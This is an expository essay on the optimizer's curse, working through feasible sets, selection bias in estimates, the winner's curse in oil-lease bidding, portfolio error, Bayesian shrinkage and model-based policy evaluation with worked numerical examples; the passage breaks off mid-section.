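# The optimizer's curse and model error at the edge of the feasible set

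## Estimates, constraints and the feasible set

Optimization is the search for the best plan that a set of limits allows. Investors use it to choose trades, and engineers use it to set the control surfaces of an aircraft. The search almost always runs on a model, a collection of formulas and estimates that stands in for the real portfolio or aircraft, and the model is always somewhat wrong. The optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*, means that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. Extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, occurs when a measure that tracks what people want over the ordinary range stops doing so at extreme values.

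A model can be accurate about nearly every plan and badly wrong about the one the optimizer returns. This need not be a coincidence, because the model's errors are not spread evenly over the plans the optimizer could choose.

### The objective, the constraints and a drawing

Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* writes the general problem as minimizing f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i. The plan, x, may be a single number or a list of thousands. The function f₀ is the objective, the quantity to be minimized. Maximizing profit also fits this form, since it is the same as minimizing the negative of profit. Each inequality fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 is a constraint, a condition that the plan must meet. Some constraints limit the plan itself, and others limit its outcome, such as the pressure that a given setting produces.

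In Boyd and Vandenberghe's account, a person states the problem and an algorithm then chooses x. The algorithm has only the stated problem to work with, so its search will not correct a wrong number in a constraint.

A farm with two crops makes the terms easy to draw. The numbers come from a wheat-and-corn example in the lecture slides *Linear Programming*. Let w be the amount of wheat and c the amount of corn. The farmer wants 80w + 60c to be as large as possible, and three resources are in short supply (call them A, B and C):

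- A: w + c ≤ 100
- B: 5w + 10c ≤ 800
- C: 2w + c ≤ 150

Neither crop can be negative. On a graph with wheat on the horizontal axis and corn on the vertical axis, each point is a plan. The limit on A is a straight line from 100 wheat to 100 corn, and the plans that satisfy it lie on or below the line. The line for B is flatter, from 160 wheat to 80 corn, and the line for C is steeper, from 75 wheat to 150 corn. The plans that satisfy all these constraints form a five-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (75, 0), (50, 50), (40, 60) and (0, 80).

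That patch is the feasible set, the set of all plans that meet every constraint. Its edge is the boundary, and the rest is the interior.

Slack is the distance between a plan and a constraint. For a resource it has a homely meaning, the amount left unused. Three plans show the possibilities:

| Plan (wheat, corn) | Return | Slack in A | Slack in B | Slack in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (40, 40) | 5,600 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
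| (50, 50) | 7,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| (60, 40) | 7,200 | 0 | 100 | −10 |

The plan (40, 40) is in the interior, with slack in every constraint. At (50, 50) the farmer has used up A and C, so those two constraints are binding (also called "active") and B is not. The plan (60, 40) needs 10 more units of C than the farmer has, and negative slack in even one constraint makes a plan infeasible. The plan (50, 50) is the best feasible plan, though (60, 40) would pay more and is ruled out only by the limit on C.

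### A plant with one limit

The farm has two dimensions. A plant with a single dial has only one, and most of the argument needs no more than that.

An operator chooses a throughput in tonnes an hour, and profit always rises with throughput. The only constraint is that above 100 tonnes an hour, the pressure in a vessel exceeds its safe limit. The true feasible set is therefore every throughput from 0 to 100. The boundary that matters is 100, so a plan of 92 has a slack of 8.

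The operator does not know that the true limit is 100 and has only an estimate from a model of the plant. If the estimate is 103, the model's feasible set runs from 0 to 103 and includes plans above 100, which exceed the vessel's real limit. If the estimate is 97, the model's set leaves out plans between 97 and 100 that are within the real limit. An estimate of 103 is an optimistic error, one that makes a limit look looser than it is (or, for an objective, makes an option look better than it is).

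There are two feasible sets, the true one and the model's. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, write them as F and F̂, where F is unknown and F̂ comes entirely from data. In their general form, a plan x is allowed if a quantity H(x) is at least γ. Nobody can observe H directly, so the analyst uses an estimate Ĥ(x) instead. To guard against error in the estimate, the analyst can subtract a safety allowance ε(x) and require Ĥ(x) − ε(x) to be at least γ.

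That allowance is a margin. Slack is the distance between a plan and a limit, and a margin is slack that somebody adds on purpose because the model may be wrong. With a margin of 6, the operator whose model gives 103 runs the plant at 97 and has a true slack of 3. The operator whose model gives 97 runs at 91 and gives up 9 tonnes an hour that the vessel could have carried. Lam and Qian's title refers to this second kind of loss, where an F̂ small enough to be safe can be so small that only poor plans are left in it.

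### What an error of 4 tonnes means

The error in the plant's estimated limit is unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes an hour. All three terms come from the study of measurement, and Ku's *Statistical Concepts in Metrology*, a handbook chapter for people who calibrate instruments, defines them plainly.

Ku starts with three micrometer readings of a steel shaft's diameter: 0.396, 0.392 and 0.401 cm. Each reading is an equally good estimate of the diameter, and their average is 0.3963 cm. With more readings, the average approaches a fixed number, which Ku calls the limiting mean. Bias is the difference between the limiting mean and the true value, and an estimate is unbiased when that difference is zero.

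"Unbiased" describes how a method performs on average over many repetitions, so a single estimate from an unbiased method can still be wrong. Suppose a hundred teams of engineers each build a model of a plant from their own data, and the plant's true limit is 100. If their method is unbiased, the hundred estimated limits will average close to 100, but one team may get 93 and another 107. The operator has only one estimate, from one model. An average can also be steady but wrong. If a micrometer reads 0.01 cm too high, taking more readings will make the average diameter more stable, but it will still be about 0.01 cm too high.

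The standard deviation measures how widely the estimates scatter. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the estimates and their limiting mean, taken over a very large number of estimates. If a method gave 96 half the time and 104 the other half, the limiting mean would be 100, every distance would be 4, every square would be 16, and the standard deviation would be 4. The standard deviation has the same units as the quantity being measured, so the plant's figure is in tonnes an hour.

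Real errors seldom take just two values. Ku notes that measurements usually spread about evenly on either side of a central value, with small deviations more common than large ones. The normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve, describes this pattern. Its mean and standard deviation define it completely, so we can use the plant's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 4 to calculate how often the estimate will fall in any given range. According to Ku's table, about 68.3% of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the mean, between 96 and 104. About 95.5% fall between 92 and 108, and 99.7% between 88 and 112. The curve is symmetric, so the estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

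According to Ku, no one knows from a limited number of readings whether the errors really follow this curve. For the plant, the normal curve is an assumption. It is a fairly optimistic one, because some quantities have heavy tails, with extreme values far more common than under a normal curve.

The limit stays at 100 from hour to hour, and the 4 tonnes is the spread in the estimates that different models would give. In the doctoral thesis *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, Kruisselbrink (2012) uses the usual terms, calling uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge, which better information should reduce, and aleatory if it comes from real randomness in the system. The plant's error is epistemic, although Kruisselbrink admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which kind is present.

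### Errors of value and errors of feasibility

A model can be wrong about what a plan is worth or whether it is allowed. Kruisselbrink writes these errors separately, so the analyst sees f(x) + z_f(x) instead of the true objective f(x), and g(x) + z_g(x) instead of the true constraint g(x), where each z is an error. The error can also start in the inputs, for example when a valve never opens to quite the position the operator sets, but it still affects the decision through the objective, a constraint, or both.

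The farm shows how different the results are. Start with an error of value. The farmer's figures say that wheat returns 80 a unit, the optimizer returns the plan (50, 50), and the expected return is 7,000. Suppose wheat in fact returns 70. The farmer gets 6,500. The shortfall of 500 is the disappointment, the estimated value of the chosen plan minus its true value. Yet (50, 50) is still the best plan available at the true price, so the farmer could not have done better by knowing it. Regret, the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the chosen one, is zero. If wheat returns only 50, the plan brings in 5,500 and the disappointment grows to 1,500. Now a better plan did exist, since (40, 60) would have brought in 5,600, but the regret is only 100. Disappointment and regret can be very far apart, and a person who cares about making good choices should mostly mind the regret. (A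 person who has borrowed against the 7,000 will mind the disappointment.)

In all of these cases the plan remained one that the farmer could carry out. Wrong prices cannot use up a resource.

The error can also be in a constraint while the prices are correct. If someone records 160 units of resource C when there are only 150, the optimizer correctly solves the problem it is given and produces (60, 40), the forbidden plan from the table, with a return of 7,200. The farmer then runs out of C before completing the plan.

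How much the error matters depends on the constraint. If C is something the farmer can buy more of, the error costs money and so resembles an error of value. Kruisselbrink also describes constraints with no sharp edge, such as a rule that the temperature "should not be too high", which a plan can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. But the limit on the plant's pressure vessel is sharp, and a throughput of 101 violates it however good the profit looks.

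Writers on planning under uncertainty have long distinguished between these matters. Censor and Zenios (1997), in *Parallel Optimization*, separate a solution that is "robust with respect to optimality" from one that is "robust with respect to feasibility". A plan can have either property without the other. For example, a very cautious throughput of 60 would stay feasible under almost any error in the estimated limit but would be far from the best the plant can do.

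In the plant, the operator is right that more throughput means more profit, so the only possible errors are errors of feasibility. The optimizer's curse, in its original form, is about errors of value, where the decision-maker can choose any of the options but is unsure what each is worth. Many real problems have both kinds of error.

Kruisselbrink also distinguishes stationary error, which behaves the same way for every candidate plan, from non-stationary error, whose behaviour varies from plan to plan. A model of the plant with non-stationary error might be accurate to within a tonne at 60 tonnes an hour, where it has years of records behind it, and much less accurate at 99. With stationary error, every plan's error might come from the same bell curve, centred on zero. A plan drawn at random will then have an error that averages zero. The error in the returned decision, the plan that the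 optimizer outputs, need not average zero, because the optimizer chose that plan by comparing estimates that included the errors.

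## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

Two options are each worth exactly 100. The analyst comparing them does not know this and has to estimate each one. Each estimate comes out at 110 or 90 with equal chances, whatever the other does, so both are unbiased. The analyst picks the option with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if they are level. Four cases are equally likely:

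| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Estimate of the chosen option | Disappointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| 110 | 90 | 110 | 10 |
| 90 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

The chosen option's estimate averages 105 and the option is worth 100, so the average disappointment is 5. The analyst overestimates the chosen option if either estimate is too high, and underestimates it only if both are too low. The example is Smith and Winkler's, with numbers added.

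### The theorem and its proof

The same thing happens with any number of options and with almost any kind of error. Suppose n options have true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Smith and Winkler define the true value as what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when working out the true value would cost millions. Each estimate is unbiased, so the expected value of Vᵢ is μᵢ.

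Let c be the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. The disappointment is V_c − μ_c, and the theorem is that its expected value is at least zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps (though he calls the disappointment "regret"):

- V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b, because no option is truly worth more than b.
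- V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b, because no option has a higher estimate than c.

Both inequalities hold whatever the errors are, so the disappointment is always at least V_b − μ_b, the error in the estimate of the truly best option. Because that estimate is unbiased, its error averages zero, and the expected disappointment cannot be negative.

The chosen option c's estimate can be too high on average even though every option's estimate is unbiased, because which option is chosen depends on the errors. In the table, A's estimate averages 100 over all four cases, but 105 over the occasions when A is chosen.

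The proof requires an unbiased estimate only for the truly best option, so the result holds even if every other estimate is biased low. The errors do not have to be normal, independent or equally large.

When is the expected disappointment strictly above zero? Split the disappointment into three parts:

V_c − μ_c = (μ_b − μ_c) + (V_c − V_b) + (V_b − μ_b)

The first bracket is the value the analyst loses by choosing a worse option, and the second is the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's estimate. Neither can be negative, and the third bracket averages zero. The expected disappointment is therefore zero only if the first two brackets are always zero, which means that the truly best option always has the highest estimate and the analyst never picks a worse one. If there is any chance that another option's estimate exceeds V_b, the expected disappointment is positive. With independent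 normal errors, that chance always exists, though it may be tiny.

The expected disappointment cannot exceed the expected value of the largest error among all n estimates, because the error in the chosen option's estimate is never larger than that. It reaches this limit when all the options have the same true value, because then the highest estimate is the one with the largest error.

A large enough gap between the best option and the rest removes the effect entirely. If no estimate can be off by more than 10 and the best option is worth over 20 more than any other, errors cannot change which option has the highest estimate. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove a version of this for the common machine learning practice of scoring several models on the same test data and reporting the best score. They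 consider equally good models whose scores differ only by luck, and ask how much one more test case should raise the top score. The expected rise is greatest when the scores are level and zero when the leader is ahead by more than twice the largest amount by which one case can move a score.

### How large the overestimate is

If three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so seven times in eight the analyst chooses an option that looks better than it is. In general, if each of n independent estimates has probability F(x) of falling below x, the highest has probability F(x)ⁿ of doing so. With ten such options, all the estimates fall below zero only once in 1,024 times.

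The figure of 0.85 scales with the error. Three equally good projects, each with an estimate whose standard deviation is $2 million, give an expected disappointment of $1.7 million, whether the projects are worth $5 million or $500 million. More options make it worse:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
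| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

When errors are normally distributed, the expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles it, and with n options it can never exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations of the error, which is about 5.3 for a million options. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, though, the largest of a thousand errors can be enormous.

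Better measurement shrinks the overestimate at the same rate as it shrinks the standard error. Suppose ten models answer 100 true-or-false questions by pure guesswork. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the standard deviation of a score is 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten should score about 58%. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is half a point, and the best should score about 50.8%. De la Pena and colleagues track how the excess builds up as test results come in. If the models are equally good, the leader's surplus of correct answers grows with the square root of the number of questions, so half of the final surplus comes from the first quarter of the test. Because the surplus grows more slowly than the number of questions, the excess in the average score shrinks.

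Real options are seldom equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with an error standard deviation of 1. These are the correct results for a few values of Δ:

| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
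| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 2.8 | 0.08 | 98% |

The effect fades slowly as the gap widens. With a gap of one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four, but the expected disappointment is still almost two-thirds of what it is in a tie.

The disappointment figures in the 2006 paper are too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, attribute this to an error in their simulation model that Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out. The paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, and 0.05 instead of 0.21 for a gap of 2. The correction does not describe the error further, but the old numbers are close to the result of comparing the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one, which leaves out the loss from choosing wrongly. The old table is still in circulation,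 and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce it twelve years after the correction.

### Poorly measured options win too often

So far we have assumed that every estimate is equally accurate. In practice, a company may have served one market for years and know it well, but know almost nothing about five others.

Suppose the familiar option is worth exactly 0 and its estimate has no error. The five unfamiliar options each have a true value of −1, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose the familiar one only if the other five estimates are all below 0. Each has a 63% chance of being below 0, which requires an error of less than +1, so the chance that all five are is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the analyst picks one of the five worse options.

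The chosen option has an average estimate of about 2.6 and an average true value of −0.9. The expected disappointment is therefore about 3.5, more than three times the real difference between the good option and the bad ones.

The estimate for a poorly measured option can be far too low or far too high. A large underestimate makes the option lose, which changes nothing if the option is bad, because it would have lost anyway. A large overestimate makes it win, and five unfamiliar options give five chances for that to happen. With only one unfamiliar option in the comparison, the analyst would choose wrongly 37% of the time, and with ten, 99% of the time.

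The size of the error matters as much as the number of options. For the same five options, if the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, one of the worse options would have the highest estimate 58% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this would happen 11% of the time.

Large errors alone do not make an option win too often. If two options are equally good, but one is known exactly and the other is measured badly, the badly measured one comes out ahead half the time, which is its fair share. Noisy options win too often when several of them compete with an accurate one. If all six options in the company's example were truly worth 0, the familiar one would win only if the other five estimates all fell below 0. If each estimate independently had an even chance of doing so, that would happen 1 time in 32, whereas a random choice would pick the familiar option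 1 time in 6.

This is a more serious matter than an inflated forecast. When every estimate is equally noisy, an analyst who knows nothing else about the options can do no better than to pick the highest, even though it will probably disappoint. When some estimates are much noisier than others, picking the highest can be the wrong rule. (Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves the noisier estimates further toward a prior average before anyone compares them.)

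### When the errors are shared

The figures so far assume that the errors are independent, but Smith and Winkler point out that they often are not. A company comparing ways to develop an oil field will probably use the same estimate of the oil in the ground for all of them, and a study of several research strategies may rest on one guess at the chance of technical success. If the shared estimate is too high, every option looks too good.

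A shared error of this kind raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it cannot change their order. Suppose the two options worth 100 in the table always get the same estimate, which is 110 or 90 equally often. The overestimates and underestimates then cancel out, and the average disappointment falls from 5 to 0.

When the options share part of their error, the expected disappointment shrinks but does not disappear. If the options are equally good and every pair of normal errors has the same correlation ρ, the expected disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For three options, it falls from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.9. The reduction is slow at first because the disappointment depends on the part of each error that the other options do not share, and at a correlation of 0.5 that part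 still has 71% of the original standard deviation.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose an analyst forecasts how two products will divide a fixed market, so that overestimating one means underestimating the other by the same amount. One estimate is then always 110 and the other 90. The analyst picks the 110 and overestimates by 10, twice the figure for independent errors.

Correlation between errors does not make any estimate more accurate, however. If the company has overestimated the oil in the ground by 30%, whichever plan it chooses will disappoint, and comparing more plans will not expose the problem. The shared error drops out of the *average* disappointment because, over many such decisions, it makes estimates too low as often as too high. A company that develops only one oil field does not make enough of these decisions for the error to average out.

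### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil industry. In 1971, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. Oil companies had been buying drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico by sealed bid, and the engineers wrote that, excluding the years before 1950, the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union".

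Their explanation was that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high for the tracts it wins. A later paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, tested this hypothesis in a formal model and found that it held much more generally.

This is the winner's curse, which the economist Richard Thaler made widely known outside the oil industry. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two versions. In the harsher one, the winning bid is more than the tract is worth, and the company loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the company's experts estimated, so the company is disappointed but may still profit.

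The milder version of the winner's curse is closely related to the optimizer's curse, and in the simplest case the arithmetic is identical. Suppose six companies make independent, unbiased estimates of the same tract, and the one with the highest estimate wins. This is equivalent to choosing among six options of equal true value, and the winner has overestimated the tract by 1.27 standard deviations on average. In an auction, however, many bidders value one object and none of them sees all the estimates, whereas in the optimizer's curse one decision-maker values many objects, sees every estimate and picks the highest. The optimizer's curse would affect even a person choosing alone among free options.

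A bidder who faces more competitors has to bid higher to win, but also has more reason to bid low, because winning against a larger field suggests a larger overestimate. People are bad at allowing for this overestimate. In laboratory auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin ran in the 1980s, small groups of bidders typically made 65% of the profit that a model of rational bidding predicted. Larger groups lost $0.88 per auction, when the model predicted a profit of $4.68.

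The curse can occur even when the average estimate is too low. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but because the highest bid won each auction, the winning bids averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions.

Studies of real oil leases provide decent evidence that many companies bid too much, but whether the companies lost money overall depends on the assumptions used. Thaler reports that Walter Mead and two colleagues examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, with 62% of the leases dry. Kenneth Hendricks and two colleagues studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and other different assumptions, and found that the companies had made money overall. They also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders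 would have earned more by cutting all their bids, and that Texaco should have cut its bids by almost 85%.

Keith Brown made the same argument without an auction in a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* in 1974. A firm considers many investment projects and approves a few. Even if its revenue forecasts are unbiased over all the projects it considers, the approved projects will tend to earn less than forecast, because the firm approves projects for their high forecasts.

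J. Richard Harrison and James March generalized the point in 1984, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. They called the gap between what a decision-maker expected and what happened "postdecision surprise", and showed that it tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Thaler illustrates this with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire will be, and the more likely the hire is to fall short of its hopes.

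Smith and Winkler cite all three of these works in their 2006 paper. By then the basic result was decades old, but they argued that professional decision analysts did not properly understand it. They proved it for value estimates in general, calculated its size, named it and proposed a correction. They also suggested that the curse may help explain why executives are sceptical of the analyses they commission. An executive who has seen recommended projects repeatedly fall short of their forecasts may suspect the analysts of bias, even though unbiased analysts would have produced the same record.

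The statistician Andrew Gelman independently found the same problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, in a 2007 paper about decision trees. Gelman (2026) recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler had studied one choice among many options, while his own paper dealt with many choices between two. For example, a health service might pick the better-looking of two equally good treatments for each of 100 groups of patients. If the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the service overestimates its chosen treatment by an average of 0.56 per group. Averaging over the 100 groups cancels most of the random scatter but none of this bias, so the forecast of the programme's average benefit is too high by 0.56, give or take about 0.08.

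## What the overestimate costs and how far it can be corrected

An overestimate does not always mean a bad choice. Among equally good options every choice has zero regret, however large the disappointment.

When the options differ, some of the disappointment is regret. For Smith and Winkler's three options, with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and an error standard deviation of 1, the two quantities behave quite differently:

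| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Regret peaks when the gap is a little under one standard deviation, because mistakes do little harm at smaller gaps and are rare at larger ones.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show that disappointment minus regret equals the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option. They also point out that regret depends only on which option the analyst picks, not on its estimated value. Subtracting 10 from every estimate would lower disappointment by 10 and leave regret unchanged. In their simulated experiments, picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average gave the least regret whenever the treatments really differed. Corrections also tend to add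 noise. A company testing a replacement for a web page that already works well may find, after correcting for bias, that it can no longer tell whether the replacement is better.

Gelman likewise sees the curse as an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision. That is right when the options are equally well measured, but not for the company in the last section, which knew one market well and five badly and had an average regret of 0.9.

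### Do portfolio optimizers maximize error?

In mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's expected return and how the returns vary together. An optimizer then finds the portfolio weights with the best trade-off between return and risk. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that this procedure tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. If the investor has overestimated an asset's return or underestimated its risk, the optimizer puts too much money into it. Michaud wrote that without constraints the result can be worse than splitting the money equally, which requires no estimates. But he thought the method made efficient use of information, and he recommended adjusting the inputs and adding sensible constraints.

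In 2006 Mark Kritzman published a reply, *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?*, which by Michaud's account dismissed the charge as hype. It had two examples, one with eight country indices whose returns were nearly identical and one with four very different indices. Small errors should cause little regret in either case. A tiny error can move a lot of money between two countries with almost the same return and risk, but the investor loses little as a result. When two assets are very different, a small error will seldom change which one looks better.

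Michaud (2019), in a *Comment on* Kritzman's paper, tested the examples by simulation. He treated Kritzman's inputs as the truth, simulated 60 months of returns, optimized a portfolio using only those months, and scored it with the true inputs. The score is a utility, which rises with return and falls with risk. For the eight countries, the averages were:

| Risk aversion | Optimized on the true inputs | Equal weights | Optimized on 60 months of returns |
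| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

Since Michaud scored every portfolio with the true inputs, these shortfalls are regret. Optimizing on 60 months of returns lost 1.2, 2.0 and 2.9 units of utility, while equal weighting lost only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The loss grows with risk aversion, so a good part of it probably comes from reduced diversification, because the optimizer puts large weights on a few countries that happened to do well.

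I would not read this as evidence that equal weights are better in general. They were within 0.1 of the best possible score in the top row, so the example suits them unusually well. With the four dissimilar indices, the optimized portfolio did about as well as equal weighting. Michaud also heads an investment firm with a rival optimization method. Still, his simulation shows that input errors can substantially hurt performance even among assets that are close substitutes, where one might expect them to be harmless.

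Equal weighting ignores the estimates, and a plain optimizer takes them at face value. Shrinkage is a compromise between these extremes.

### How shrinkage works

Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as evidence about the true value, to be combined with what the analyst believed beforehand. Let the prior for an option's true value μ be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The estimate V is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule makes the probability density of μ, once V is known, proportional to the product of two bell curves:

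exp[−(μ − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)² / 2σ²]

The product is another bell curve, called the posterior, whose mean is at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, so (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

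Take two options with a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 3:

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight w | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 8.5 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 9/45 = 0.20 | 6.4 |

B has the higher estimate, but A is the better choice after the correction. B would be the better choice only if its estimate were above 22. There is still about a 26% chance that B is truly better than A.

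If B's error also had a standard deviation of 2, its corrected value would be 9.8 and B would stay ahead. When all the options have the same prior and the same error size, they also have the same w, so shrinkage pulls the estimates closer together without changing their order. The analyst makes the same choice with the same regret, and only the value the analyst expects from it changes.

### Why a correct posterior does not disappoint

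Raw estimates are unbiased when the true values are held fixed, but the analyst knows the estimates and not the true values. A commenter on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler calling this an issue of "proper conditioning".

If the prior and the error model are right, each option's true value is on average equal to its posterior mean across all the occasions on which the analyst would see the same estimates. The analyst picks the same option on all these occasions, because the choice depends only on the estimates, so the chosen option's true value also equals its posterior mean on average. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so the expected disappointment is zero, however many options there are.

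Shrinkage does not reduce regret. Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 3. The highest raw estimate averages 11.5, but the option behind it is worth only 8.3 on average. Here w is one half, so shrinkage lowers the average estimate for that option to 8.3 and removes the average disappointment. The best of the ten is worth 9.6 on average, so the expected regret is about 1.35 both before and after the correction, and only better measurement can reduce it.

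### The prior is also a model

All of this assumes that the prior is right. If the analyst in the ten-option example thought the prior standard deviation was 6, w would be 0.8 and the average promise 10.2, for a disappointment of about 2. With a prior standard deviation of 1.5, the average promise would be 6.3 and the analyst would be pleasantly surprised by about 2. A wrong prior can also change the choice. B ranks above A if the prior standard deviation is above 8.7, or if the prior mean is above 9.2.

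One commenter on lukeprog's post said it was not obvious what prior to use. Another worried that the adjusted values still rest on earlier estimates, so the correction might just mask old mistakes.

I think the best reply is that ranking options by their raw estimates also assumes a prior. As τ grows without limit, w approaches 1 and the correction disappears. Using raw estimates therefore means treating a value of 5 million as just as plausible as a value of 5, which hardly anyone believes about a real project.

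An analyst can also estimate the prior from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. The variance of the estimates is about the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so if the estimates have a variance of 18 and the errors have a variance of 9, the true values have a variance of about 9. With only ten options this is rough, because the measured variance of the estimates will typically be off by nearly half. A company with thousands of past experiments can estimate the prior much more accurately.

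In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) work on experiments of that scale at Meta. They accept that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection, and therefore give each experiment its own shrinkage factor. A 2026 paper of the same title presents a version of the model in which the prior variance of an experiment's effect is a common factor times a local one. An experiment with a strikingly large result can have a large local factor, so the model shrinks that result less. This makes the prior's exact shape matter less, but somebody still has to choose the distribution of the local factors.

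### Accurate models that still mislead

Shrinkage is simplest when each option has its own estimate with a known error, but many decisions lack such estimates. For example, a hospital that wants to pick a drug for each patient is choosing a policy, a rule that assigns treatments to people according to their characteristics, and there are far too many policies to measure one by one. To know how well a new policy would have worked, the hospital needs to know what would have happened to past patients on drugs they never took. Model-based evaluation uses a fitted model to predict these outcomes.

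Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined how common this is. They searched ten years of *Management Science* and found 875 papers. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining 111 papers in full. Fifty-five papers estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement, and 53 of those used model-based evaluation. Of those 53, 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Only nine papers gave confidence intervals for the improvement, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey covers only one journal, and the screening may have missed some papers, but a proportion as high as 53 out of 55 is unlikely to be due to chance.

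Some of the papers defended their estimates. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy, 19 cited its stability when refitted on other samples, and seven cited its calibration, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, a form of sample splitting.

Sample splitting removes the simplest form of the curse. Suppose the analyst choosing between the two options worth 100 picks one using half the data, then estimates its value again using the other half. The errors in the second half did not affect the choice, so the new estimate averages 100. But the choice then uses only half the data, which can increase the regret.

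Evaluating the chosen option with a model fitted to the other half of the data corrects the overestimate only if that model's errors average zero for that option. If the models from both halves have the same bias, the evaluation will repeat the error that led to the choice. Bastani and colleagues construct two cases in which this happens.

In one case the model has the wrong shape. A treatment can take any value from 0 to 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as the treatment goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at 1. (The numbers are illustrative, and the proof covers a family of such curves.) The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data from randomly assigned treatments and fits a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line has a slope of 99.5. Its error never exceeds 1.5 up to a treatment of 0.99, and its root-mean-square error over the whole range is under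 6. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks a treatment of 1, with a predicted benefit of 99.5 and a true benefit of 0. Refitting on a fresh sample gives the same line, so sample splitting does not help.

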